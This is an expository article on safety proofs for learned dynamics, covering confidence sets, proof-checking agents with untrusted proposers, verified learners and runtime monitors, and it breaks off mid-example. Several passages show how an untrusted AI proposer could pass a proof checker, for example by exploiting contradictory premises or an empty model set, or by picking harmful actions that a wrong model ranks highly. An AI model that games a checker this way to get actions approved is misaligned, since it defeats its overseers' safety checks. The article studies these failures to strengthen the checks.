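# Realizability and model misspecification in high-probability bounds on learned dynamics

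## How a learned model becomes a premise in a proof about an action

Realizability is the assumption that the process that generated the data is one of the learner's candidate models. Much of statistical learning theory assumes this, often for convenience, because it lets a theorist work out how quickly the data will identify the true process. When the true process is not among the candidates, which statisticians call misspecification, guarantees that depend on realizability no longer follow.

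An engineer can let a machine learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, put error bars around what it learned, and then prove that some action is safe for everything inside the error bars. A computer can check every line of that proof, but the proof covers the real surroundings only if they lie inside the error bars. The usual theorem showing that they do assumes that the real surroundings are among the models considered and do not change.

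### Dynamics, model classes and bounds

Suppose a delivery cart carries parcels over a narrow footbridge. A state describes the situation at one moment, here whether the cart is on the near side, on the far side or in the water. An action is something the cart can do, here cross or wait. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. For example, crossing from the near side might end on the far side with probability 0.98 and in the water with probability 0.02.

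Together these pieces form a Markov decision process, or MDP, which *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) defines as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function that assigns a probability to each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state may depend on the current state and action, but not on anything earlier. If every crossing weakened the bridge, the cart's three states would not be enough, and the state would have to include a count of past crossings. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "cross when on the near side, otherwise wait".

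The model class is the set of candidate dynamics that the learner considers. For the cart, it could contain one model for each possible value of p, a fixed probability of falling at each crossing. Schnitzer and colleagues use a more structured class in their example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the learner knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂ for that position but not the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Each pair of reliabilities gives one model. Realizability then means that a single pair gives the right probability at every position.

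A wide model class can still exclude the true dynamics. The cart's class contains every possible value of p, but it excludes a world in which wind changes the chance of a fall, because wind is not part of the state. The proof also requires stationarity, the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time. The bridge's dynamics at the next crossing must be the same as those that produced the data.

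A confidence set contains the models that remain plausible given the data, and it includes the true model with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumptions hold. Suppose the cart has crossed 1,000 times and fallen 20 times. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) turns such a count into an interval for the probability of a fall, p, using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the underlying probability. For N trials and error rate γ, the interval extends √(log(2/γ)/(2N)) to either side of the estimate. With γ = 0.05, that is about 0.043, so the interval for p runs from 0 to roughly 0.063. The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if someone kept repeating the thousand crossings, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true p in the long run.

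An MDP has many unknown probabilities, and their intervals must all be correct at once. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of state-action-state combinations. Three states and two actions give eighteen intervals, each with an error allowance of about 0.0028, and the cart's interval for a fall would widen to about 0.077. This widening is fairly modest, but it grows with the size of the model.

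The interval is also a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which guarantees an error of at most a stated size (the "approximately", here 0.043) with probability at least 1 − δ (the "probably", here 0.95). Regret, by contrast, is the total reward a learner loses relative to a stated comparison policy. If the best policy would have earned 100 in delivery fees and the cart earned 90 while learning, its regret is 10.

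The chance p is distinct from δ. p is a property of the bridge and stays the same however much data the cart collects. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls this kind of randomness aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the value of p comes from limited data, and more data can reduce it.

### An agent that acts only on checked proofs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, studied agents that take an action only after a formal proof justifies it. It was interested in agents that rewrite their own code. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Requiring a proof before acting also works for ordinary actions, because in the institute's formal model a change to the agent's code is an action like any other.

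Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the design the suggester-verifier architecture. The agent makes an observation o. A fallback policy supplies a default action, which could be to do nothing. Meanwhile a suggester, which may be very clever and which nobody fully trusts, searches for something better. It returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof of what the paper calls the target theorem:

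EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

EU is expected utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good an action's outcome is on average. The agent checks the proof and takes action a if it is valid. If the proof is invalid or missing, the agent takes the fallback action. As long as the theorems of the underlying formal theory are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is. The target theorem can also state a condition other than a utility comparison, such as "crossing ends in the water with probability at most 0.1" for the cart. A proof-checking agent is any agent that acts on a proposal only if it comes with a proof, from trusted premises, that the action meets a stated condition. A trusted premise is a statement that the checker accepts without proof.

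This division of labour makes sense because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, so they need to understand only the checker, not how the proposer works. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces the idea to LCF, Robin Milner's proof system from the 1970s, and argues that language models now make good untrusted proposers.

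Amin's example involves a programming-language interpreter that programs can modify while it runs. The checker accepts a change that lets a number act as a multiplier, so that "2 3 4" evaluates to 24, because the change comes with a proof that it preserves existing behaviour. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The interpreter's definition contains everything these proofs need, whereas a proof about the cart has no such definition of the bridge to rely on.

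In the institute's design, the corresponding definition is part of the function EU, which holds, in Fallenstein and Soares's words, "essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to calculate it. The checker verifies theorems about the function as defined. If the definition describes the wrong environment, those theorems may not hold in the real one, even though their proofs are valid.

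*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows how much such an agent has to prove about its surroundings. Before the agent may build a successor, it must prove in its own theory, among other things, that its action will cause the successor to run the intended program. Soares later relaxes this requirement to allow for cosmic rays, hardware failures and interference by other agents. The agent must then prove that building the successor is still worthwhile after accounting for the chance of failure, and it must derive that chance from its theory too. In Botworld, a toy grid world that Soares uses as an example, an agent that knows the rules can derive what it needs from them. In a physical environment, the agent must get the facts from elsewhere, most obviously from data.

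Most of the 2014 paper on self-reference concerns a separate difficulty. An agent could approve a successor that also acts on proofs if it could assume that whatever the successor proves is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out this assumption when both use the same theory, because a consistent theory of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares call the resulting inability to approve even harmless rewrites the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb. They separate this assumption about proof systems from their assumptions about the environment, which a full solution to the Löbian obstacle would leave unchanged.

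### The three-step inference

With a confidence set in hand, the argument for an action runs as follows.

1. If the true dynamics are in the model class and are stationary, the confidence set contains them with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The action is safe under every model in the confidence set.
3. So the action is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose "safe" means that the cart falls with probability at most 0.1. The interval for p ends at 0.063, so crossing is safe under every remaining model, and this conclusion holds with probability at least 0.95. The two probabilities can be combined into a single bound on the risk. If the cart crosses only when its interval lies entirely below 0.1, the probability that it attempts the next crossing and falls is at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, taken over the whole procedure of gathering data and then deciding.

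Schnitzer and colleagues use the same inference for whole policies. They look for a policy whose worst-case value over the confidence set is as high as possible, and conclude that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy achieves at least that value on the real system. Checking the worst case is enough for step 2, because the policy does at least as well under every other model in the set. Finding the worst case can be computationally hard when the same unknown quantity affects many transitions. A common remedy is to replace the confidence set with a larger set of simpler shape that contains it, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) do in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* for systems made of several components. The checker may then reject some safe actions, but it will not approve one that is unsafe under a model in the original set.

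Another reason to use a confidence set with an untrusted proposer is that its guarantee covers all actions at once. If the set contains the true dynamics, every conclusion that holds throughout the set is true, even if the proposer saw the data first and searched thousands of actions for one that would pass. Separate 95% bounds for 1,000 actions would protect much less, because as many as 50 of them could be wrong on average, and a proposer that looks for favourable bounds is likely to find those.

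The agent also needs protection if it keeps learning and deciding. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a bound that covers all time steps and all proposed actions together. Its learner starts with a set I of theories, gives each theory i a prior probability P(i), and updates these probabilities on the data Z. Write i* for the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the updated probability of i* never falls below δP(i*). In that case the true probability of harm from an action x is at most

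the largest value, over all i in I, of P(i | Z) · P(harm | i, Z, x) / (δP(i*)).

Since P(i* | Z) is at least δP(i*), multiplying the true harm probability by P(i* | Z)/(δP(i*)) can't make it smaller. Replacing i* with whichever theory in I gives the largest value can't make it smaller either, because i* is in I. This is the only step that uses realizability. The bound also divides by P(i*), so it is very loose if the true theory had a tiny prior probability.

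A proof checker can verify step 2, which is algebra or optimisation over an explicitly defined set. It can also verify Hoeffding's inequality and the probability argument in the Bayesian case, since both are theorems. It cannot verify the condition after "if" in step 1, because the axioms of set theory cannot establish that wind has no effect on the cart or that nobody has loosened a plank since last week. Evidence about the bridge might support that condition, but it would not prove it.

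### Stating the condition or dropping it

There are two ways to write the statistical result into the checker's list of trusted premises. A conditional premise keeps the assumptions: "if the true dynamics are in the class and stationary, the set contains them with probability at least 0.95." An unconditional premise drops them: "the set contains the true dynamics with probability at least 0.95." Only the conditional premise is a theorem, because the unconditional one is a claim about the actual bridge.

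It is easy to mistake a conditional guarantee for an unconditional one. The soundness theorem in Schnitzer and colleagues' 2026 paper begins "With probability at least 1 − δ" and states no condition on the model class. The paper's setup, which comes earlier, assumes that the real system is an instance of a known parametric model and that the transition samples are independent draws from the same distribution. This is normal in mathematical writing, but anyone who copies only the theorem's sentence into a proof checker omits those conditions.

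The conditional premise lets the checker derive only "if the assumptions hold, crossing is safe with probability at least 0.95". An agent that requires an unconditional target theorem cannot act on that, so the designers must either relax the target theorem or add the assumptions to the list as a separate trusted premise. If they add them, the agent takes the same actions as it would with the unconditional version, but the assumptions are now stated separately, so people can dispute them and a monitor can watch for signs that they have failed. One such sign is data that rule out every model in the set, which makes *every* action trivially "safe under every model in the set".

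Doubt about the assumptions can also be quantified. If an engineer is 90% confident that the assumptions hold, and the 0.95 applies when they do, the argument supports a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 that crossing is safe. Further crossings can push δ towards zero, but the guaranteed probability can't rise above 0.9 unless the engineer becomes more confident in the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for longer plans. If a model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per step, a figure that has to come from outside the proof, then a proof that covers 1,000 steps within the model justifies only about 37% confidence in the real world (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

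### Why a regret bound is a poor substitute

Many results about learning agents bound regret instead of giving a confidence set. A regret bound is a reasonable guarantee for a system that will make many small decisions, but a poor premise for a proof about any one of them.

Suppose a theorem limits the cart's regret to 100 over 10,000 trips. The cart could lose 0.01 on every trip, or lose 50 on each of two trips and nothing on the others, and the bound does not indicate whether the next crossing is one of those two. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) makes this criticism of regret bounds in general, and adds that they must grow with the number of episodes, so even an algorithm with optimal regret may make infinitely many mistakes. If the comparison policy is the best possible one, no single expected loss can exceed the total, so a bound smaller than the loss from one disaster would let the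 checker rule out any trip with an expected loss that large, but a bound that grows with the number of trips will eventually exceed the loss from a disaster.

Reinforcement learning researchers also use "PAC" for a limit on the number of episodes in which a learner falls short by more than a chosen amount. This limit has much the same problem, since it does not identify those episodes or cap how bad they are.

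Regret also measures reward against a comparison policy, which may itself be unsafe. For example, a cart with zero regret will cross in a gale if doing so gives the highest average reward.

Many algorithms with regret guarantees maintain confidence bounds, which may be more useful to a proof-checking agent than the regret guarantees themselves. *Unifying PAC and Regret* obtains stronger guarantees by making these bounds hold across all episodes at once. The agent could use the bounds directly, provided that it also adopts the assumptions behind them.

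## A verified learner that needs one of its models to be right

The simplest version of the three-step inference uses no statistics, so no step has an error probability δ. An engineer writes down a finite list of models, proves for each one that a controller is safe, and lets a learner rule out models as observations contradict them. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) built such a learner and proved that it is safe if at least one model on the list is right.

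### Models that come with proofs

Fulton and Platzer model hybrid systems, in which software makes decisions at separate moments and something physical moves continuously in between. Each model is a formula of the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

Here "ctrl" is the control program and "plant" is a set of differential equations for the physical surroundings. The star means that the two alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that a system starting in a state that satisfies "init" will reach only safe states. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

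A proof of this kind applies to the formula, so something has to connect it to the machine. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) does this with runtime monitors, small programs that compare the running system with the verified model. Its example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x, and the controller picks a flow f at least once every ε seconds. The model assumes that the water level changes at exactly the rate f. The controller may pick any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, because even the highest flow can't make the tank overflow before the next decision. With a maximum of 10 litres, a current level of 9 and two seconds between decisions, the limit is 0.5 litres per second.

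ModelPlex derives two checks from the verified model. The controller monitor accepts a proposed action only if the model's control program could have chosen it in the current state, so it would reject a flow of 0.8. The model monitor accepts a transition only if the model allows the earlier state to lead to the later one. Suppose the controller chose 0.5 and the level two seconds later is 10.3, perhaps because rain is getting in. No run of the model reaches that level, so the model monitor correctly raises an alarm, but by then the tank has overflowed.

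Fulton and Platzer's learner needs a list of models with these monitors attached. They generate the list with "verification-preserving model updates", which take a model and its proof and return a changed model with a matching proof. One update adds a noise term to the differential equations and makes the controller more cautious to compensate. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle. A third fits linear differential equations to past data and constructs a matching controller and proof. These updates can produce many models, but only for departures from the original model that somebody anticipated or that past data revealed.

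### The learning loop

Only two lines of the published listing enforce safety at each step. The first deletes a model from M, the list of surviving models, if its model monitor rejects the last transition. The second collects the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the models still in M. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then picks one of those actions.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The software can command a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes deliver p times what it commands. The list has three models, with p equal to 0.8, 1 and 1.2. If we ignore the delay between decisions, the car needs 40/p metres to stop, which is 50, 40 or 33 metres. At first the car has to start braking at least 50 metres from the obstacle to be safe under all three models. If a brief tap on the brakes produces a deceleration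 of 6 metres per second squared, the learner deletes the models with p = 0.8 and p = 1, and the car can then wait until it is 33 metres away.

Each deletion therefore loosens the constraint, which is the purpose of learning here. Fulton and Platzer also give a more active version of the algorithm that favours safe actions likely to rule out models. They prove that if, for every wrong model, there is always a safe action that distinguishes it from the accurate one, the list shrinks to the accurate model in the limit.

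### Where the proof uses the accurate model

Definition 4 in the paper describes a learning process "with an accurate model". The initial list must contain a model, m*, that has the standard form given above and has a proof. Whenever m*'s control program permits an action, the real environment must also respond in a way that m*'s plant allows.

The last condition, realizability, is somewhat weaker than it may sound, because a model can be accurate without being precise. For example, a model that allows the brakes to deliver anything between 0.8 and 1.2 times the command is accurate for a car whose brakes deliver 0.93 times the command.

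Theorem 1 states that if the process has an accurate model, every state it reaches is safe. The proof is by induction on the steps, with the hypothesis that the current state is safe and m* is still on the list.

1. At the start, the state is safe and m* is on the list. *This is assumed in Definition 4.*
2. The learner takes only actions that pass the controller monitor of every surviving model. Since m* is one of them, its control program permits the action.
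3. The environment responds in a way that the plant of m* allows. *This is assumed in Definition 4.*
4. The proof attached to m* covers every state that its control program and plant can reach. The new state is one of these, so it is safe.
5. The model monitor of m* accepts the transition, because m* allows it. So m* stays on the list. *This also rests on Definition 4.*

All of the safety in this argument comes from m*. The other models can only make the learner more cautious, and the argument does not use the proofs attached to them.

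The paper's definition of a model monitor guarantees that the model allows every transition the monitor accepts. Step 5 also needs the converse, that the monitor accepts every transition the model allows. ModelPlex can produce monitors with proofs of both properties. If a monitor is stricter than its model, however, the learner could delete the accurate model by mistake. A noisy sensor could have the same effect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

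Fulton and Platzer tested the learner in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where a car adjusts its speed to the car in front. An unknown factor p, drawn at random for each episode and then held constant, multiplied the relative acceleration of the two cars. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps each, the learner never crashed, while Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method by the same researchers that relies on a single model, crashed 204 times. The new learner also earned more reward.

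These experiments are good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds, but they don't test what happens when it fails, because they start from "a set of possible models that contains the one true model". The paper's introduction more loosely describes many feasible models, "one of which might be accurate", but the theorem assumes that one of them is accurate.

### An empty list blocks nothing

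Now suppose the road is icy and p is 0.5, so the car needs 80 metres to stop. It taps the brakes at 100 metres and measures a deceleration of 2.5, which contradicts all three models, so the deletion line leaves M empty. The next line collects the actions that are safe under every model in M. When M is empty, every action meets this condition because there is no model under which it could fail, so the available actions now include accelerating towards the obstacle.

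The listing has no test for an empty M, so the learner is most permissive immediately after ruling out all of its models. This is a deduction from the published listing, not something Fulton and Platzer observed in a simulation. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because an accurate model is never removed from M, so M never becomes empty if it starts with one.

A proof-checking agent can fail in the same way. Suppose its trusted premises include "p is 0.8, 1 or 1.2" and also the record of what the brakes did. Once it records the deceleration of 2.5, the premises contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises prove every statement. The derivation is very short:

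1. p is 0.8, 1 or 1.2 (trusted premise).
2. So either p is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, or accelerating is safe (from line 1, since adding an alternative to a true statement keeps it true).
3. p is not 0.8, 1 or 1.2 (from the recorded observation).
4. So accelerating is safe (from lines 2 and 3).

Every line is valid, so the checker accepts the proof. The same steps would also prove that accelerating is unsafe, but the agent only asks for a proof of safety, and the proposer decides which proof to submit. A proposer that searches for safety proofs for high-reward actions is likely to find this one, because a single contradiction is enough to prove any of those actions safe.

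Stating the assumption as a condition is not enough by itself. "If p is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, then accelerating is safe" is trivially true once the data have ruled out all three values, even if accelerating is unsafe. An agent that acts on conditional theorems must also check that the data have not refuted the condition.

An empty set of models does not contradict the premise that "the set contains the true dynamics with probability at least 0.95", because this could be one of the at most 5% of cases in which the set leaves them out. But every action is trivially safe under every model in an empty set, so an agent that followed the inference mechanically would conclude that every action is safe with probability at least 0.95.

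### Repairs, and a wrong model that nothing has contradicted

The obvious repair is to test whether M is empty before choosing an action. This takes one line of code, and there is no good reason to leave it out. If M is empty, a proof-checking agent must also withdraw the premise that one of the models is right. No general procedure can confirm that a rich set of axioms is free of contradictions, but the agent can check a finite list of models by running each model's monitor on the recorded transitions.

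The test then has to trigger a response, usually a fallback action. For the cart at the footbridge, waiting on the near side is probably harmless. For the car, the natural fallback is full braking, which works on ice at 100 metres but fails at 55. Mitsch and Platzer's fallback actions are provably safe only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without that limit, the fallback is only a best effort to reduce the damage. So the fallback also relies on an assumption about the dynamics, although a limit on the error may be much easier to defend than an exact model.

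*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for trustworthy robots, makes the related point that detecting an anomaly is useless once it is too late to intervene safely. It recommends giving each monitored assumption a required response and a deadline for it.

Another repair is to add a catch-all model that allows more outcomes than any of the others. A catch-all that allows every outcome is certainly accurate, and no observation can contradict it, so the list never becomes empty. But no action is safe under it, because it allows a crash whatever the car does. A narrower catch-all might allow the brakes to deliver anything from 0.3 to 1.3 times the command. It has a safe controller, which starts braking by 133 metres. But if this catch-all is accurate, the learner never deletes it, so the car must always start braking by 133 metres, however much it learns about its brakes.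 Finding a catch-all broad enough to include the truth but narrow enough to let the system do its job is the original modelling problem again.

The larger difficulty is a wrong model that no observation has contradicted yet. If the car reaches the ice without having braked, all three original models are still on the list. According to each of them, the car can wait until 50 metres to brake, but it actually needs 80. No monitor raises an alarm, because every transition so far has been consistent with all three models. The first observation that could reveal the error comes when the car brakes too late.

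A change in the environment can have the same effect. A car that learned p = 1.2 on a dry road has deleted the model with p = 0.8. If rain then lowers p to 0.8, the correct model was on the original list, but the learner still waits until 33 metres to brake when it needs 50. Testing for an empty list helps only after braking has contradicted the remaining model.

### Monitors for probabilistic models

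The model monitors above delete a model after observing a single transition that is impossible under that model. Probabilistic models rule out far fewer transitions. If a model gives the cart a 2% chance of falling at each crossing, three falls in a row are very unlikely but still possible, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence against the model.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) uses a betting scheme to test a whole set of models at once. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets all its current wealth on each next state. Each bet's expected payoff per unit staked must be at most 1 under every model in the set. If the true dynamics are in the set, the monitor's expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at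 most 5% over a run of any length. The guarantee does not require the environment to be Markov or stationary.

The running example is an agent on a line of cells. According to the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85 and otherwise takes the agent one cell in the opposite direction. The model omits a wind that makes moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. One fair bet on a move to the right pays 1.1 per unit staked if the move succeeds and 0.4 if it fails. It is fair because its expected payoff under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the agent always moves right, a monitor that starts with 1 and stakes all its money on this bet at every step reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

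How long detection takes depends a lot on what the monitor looks at. Kurečka and colleagues also considered a line of 13 cells and an agent that tries to move left nine times out of ten:

| Monitor | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| Ideal monitor that knows the wind in advance | about 130 |
| Learns from the agent's coordinates, pooling evidence across cells | about 350 |
| Learns from the probabilities that the model predicted | about 1,200 |
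| Learns each transition separately | about 2,100 |

The set of models is wrong throughout this time, and a proof-checking agent would keep using it to certify actions. Even with the ideal monitor, the agent could take 130 actions before the alarm.

Some monitors can miss an error permanently. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that scores how well a model predicted each observed state and computes an interval, valid at all times with high probability, for the model's average score. "Alignment" here means the fit between a model and the system it describes. Suppose the agent in the wind moves left and right equally often. It fails on 5% of its moves to the right and 45% of its moves to the left, for an average of 25%, the centre of the model's interval. Kurečka and colleagues point out that a monitor given only the predicted probabilities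 cannot detect the wind in this case, however long it runs.

Kurečka and colleagues also compared monitors on simulated runs of 10,000 steps, counting only the 210,221 runs in which an idealised monitor with access to the true dynamics raised an alarm. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of these, a score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the monitor that learns each transition separately missed 21.5%. The results are encouraging for the new design, but the errors were introduced into the environments deliberately, so the 5.0% does not estimate how often such a monitor would miss an error in practice.

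A monitor can also check the safety argument directly. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that can be evidence of safety if its expected value changes in a prescribed way as the system moves. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests whether observed trajectories still satisfy that condition, without using a model of the dynamics. The monitor therefore does not need an accurate model, but it still needs observations to detect that the condition has failed.

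All of these monitors report only on what has already happened. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that, without assumptions about the environment, one can say little about a model's fit beyond its record so far. A good record is therefore not enough to support a premise about the next action.

### How much risk the assumption carries

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list of models with a single model with unknown quantities. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The system computes bounds on θ and φ from noisy measurements, and a safety layer called a shield applies the brakes whenever it can't verify the learning agent's proposed action. Each new bound uses part of a safety budget, which is the total probability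 of failure that the designers will tolerate, such as 10⁻⁶.

They prove that the train stays safe for the whole run with probability at least one minus the budget, provided that the environment is "compatible". Compatibility requires, among other things, that the equations correctly describe the train and that the measurement noise has the stated distribution.

A bound with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ depends heavily on the noise assumption. With Gaussian noise, such a bound from a single measurement needs a margin of about 4.75 standard deviations. An engineer who takes a thousand measurements would expect to see none that far out, so ordinary testing provides almost no evidence about whether the noise is Gaussian there.

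We can separate the two sources of risk. Let H be the event that harm occurs and A the event that the assumptions hold. Then

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A) ≤ δ + P(not A).

The first term is at most δ because the theorem limits the probability of harm to δ when the assumptions hold. The second is at most P(not A) because harm under false assumptions can't be more likely than false assumptions.

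If δ is 10⁻⁶ and there is a 5% chance that the assumptions fail, the bound is 0.050001. As with the cart's crossing, reducing δ barely lowers the bound, so almost all of the effort should go into the assumptions, even though δ is the part we can control mathematically.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general argument for catastrophic risks, using the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider as their test. An expert who calculates a tiny probability is giving the probability of the outcome *if the argument is sound*. When the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated figure, the figure is suspect. They list flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. A proof checker nearly eliminates errors in the calculation but does not address flaws in the theory or the model.

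The 5% figure is an upper limit and might be far too pessimistic, because a false assumption need not lead to harm. For example, the equations may be slightly wrong in ways that rarely matter. If harm follows in only 1% of cases where the assumptions fail, the risk from that source is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. That is still about 500 times δ, but only a hundredth of 5%.

### Selection by an untrusted proposer

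The 1% depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose the model is wrong, and 10 of the 1,000 actions it certifies as safe are harmful. An agent that picks a certified action at random picks a harmful one 1% of the time.

An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward may do much worse. If the model omits a weak plank in the bridge, it will probably overestimate both how safe it is to cross there and how quickly the cart will arrive. An error that hides a danger often also hides the resulting loss of reward, so harmful actions can rank near the top.

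For a rough estimate of how strong this effect can be, suppose the predicted rewards of the 990 harmless actions follow a normal distribution, and those of the 10 harmful ones follow the same distribution shifted upwards. With a shift of one standard deviation, the top-ranked action is harmful about 15% of the time. With a shift of three, it is harmful about 97% of the time, which raises the risk from false assumptions from 0.0005 back to nearly 0.05. If the model's errors are unrelated to its reward predictions, the shift is zero and the chance that the top-ranked action is harmful stays at 1%.

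When the set of models contains the true one, this kind of damage doesn't occur however hard the proposer searches, but without that assumption the protection is lost. The inequality above still holds, because it already counts harm as certain whenever the assumptions fail, but selection leaves much less reason to expect the real risk to be far below that limit.

Feng and colleagues also guard against an agent "*p*-hacking its way to unsafety" by choosing convenient data. If each measurement gives a bound that is wrong 5% of the time, an agent that takes 20 independent measurements and keeps the most favourable bound will be wrong about 64% of the time. Their system therefore hides the measured values from the part of the agent that decides how to combine measurements, and never uses the same measurement in more than one control cycle. These rules keep the statistics valid if the environment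 is compatible, but they do not stop the agent from choosing an action that looks good only because the equations are wrong.

Limiting the search over actions can reduce the risk of choosing a harmful one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 certified actions are harmful. If the agent picks at random from the 100 with the highest predicted reward, the probability of harm is at most 10%, however misleading the predictions are. The agent gives up some reward, and the bound depends on the number of harmful actions, which someone using a wrong model could not know.

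## Counted transitions with a hidden variable or a drifting environment

Fulton and Platzer's learner is unsafe if its list contains no accurate model. In a small environment, a learner can instead count how often each action led from each state to each other state, with a model class that contains every possible table of transition probabilities. But each table has only one row for each state and action, so even this class excludes the true dynamics if the state omits something that affects the transitions, like the wind on the footbridge, or if the dynamics change.

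### How UCRL2 learns from counts

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCRL2, a well-known algorithm of this kind. It starts out knowing only which states and actions exist. Suppose that by step t it has tried action a in state s N times. Its estimate p̂ of each transition probability is the fraction of those tries that led to each next state. Its confidence set contains every distribution p̃ with

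‖p̃(·|s,a) − p̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The left side is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all next states. If the cart's estimate is 0.98 for the far side and 0.02 for the water, a model with 0.95 and 0.05 is at L1 distance 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. A similar interval covers the average rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.

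The probability that the true MDP is outside the set at step t is at most δ/(15t⁶). These probabilities add up to less than δ over all steps, so with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true MDP at every step. This guarantee suits an agent that keeps acting, but it makes the set very wide. Suppose the cart has taken 2,000 steps, including 1,000 crossings from the near side with 20 falls. With δ = 0.05, the L1 radius is about 0.71. Half of that radius can be shifted as probability from "far side" to "water", so the set allows a fall probability of up to about 0.37. For the same crossings, the separate Hoeffding intervals in the first section gave an upper limit of 0.077.

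UCRL2 also uses its confidence set in the opposite way from a proof-checking agent. At the start of each episode, it picks the model in the set with the highest achievable average reward. It then follows a near-optimal policy for that model until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. This approach is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". If the optimistic model is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if not, it collects data that shrink the set. To find the optimistic model, UCRL2 moves as much probability as the radius allows to the most valuable next state, whereas a proof-checking agent has to move it to the worst one. The agent can use the same confidence set but not the same behaviour, because UCRL2 would take an untested, possibly dangerous action on the grounds that it might be safe.

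Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D S √(A T log(T/δ)).

Regret is measured against a policy that earns the best possible long-run average reward. Ignoring the logarithm, the average regret per step shrinks like 1/√T. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √(DSAT). Researchers have since improved on UCRL2 for stationary environments. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm with the best possible worst-case rate that also does better when outcomes are less random.

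D is the diameter of the MDP. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and D is the largest of these averages over all pairs of states. A learner that tries a bad action may need up to D steps on average to get back to a good part of the environment. If nobody can get the cart out of the water, no policy leads from the water to the near side, so D is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem therefore assumes that the learner can recover from every mistake, which often can't be assumed in a safety argument.

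The diameter also includes the time it takes to reach the water. If 2% of crossings end in the water, even the policy that gets there fastest needs 50 crossings on average, so D is at least 50. If only 0.1% do, D is at least 1,000. A safer bridge therefore gives a weaker regret bound, and if the cart can't reach the water at all, D is infinite again. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that UCRL2 can't handle unreachable states, because it keeps assuming that they might be reachable and highly rewarding.

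With three states, two actions, D = 50 and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below T only after about 1.3 billion steps. Before that it is uninformative, because a learner that earns between 0 and 1 per step can't have regret much above T.

### A variable that the state leaves out

Suppose the footbridge is sometimes icy. The cart's chance of slipping is 0.02 on a dry crossing and 0.30 on an icy one, and dry and icy crossings are equally common. The state does not include whether the bridge is icy. After 10,000 crossings the cart has slipped about 1,600 times, and Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01 gives an interval of 0.16 ± 0.016 for the chance of slipping.

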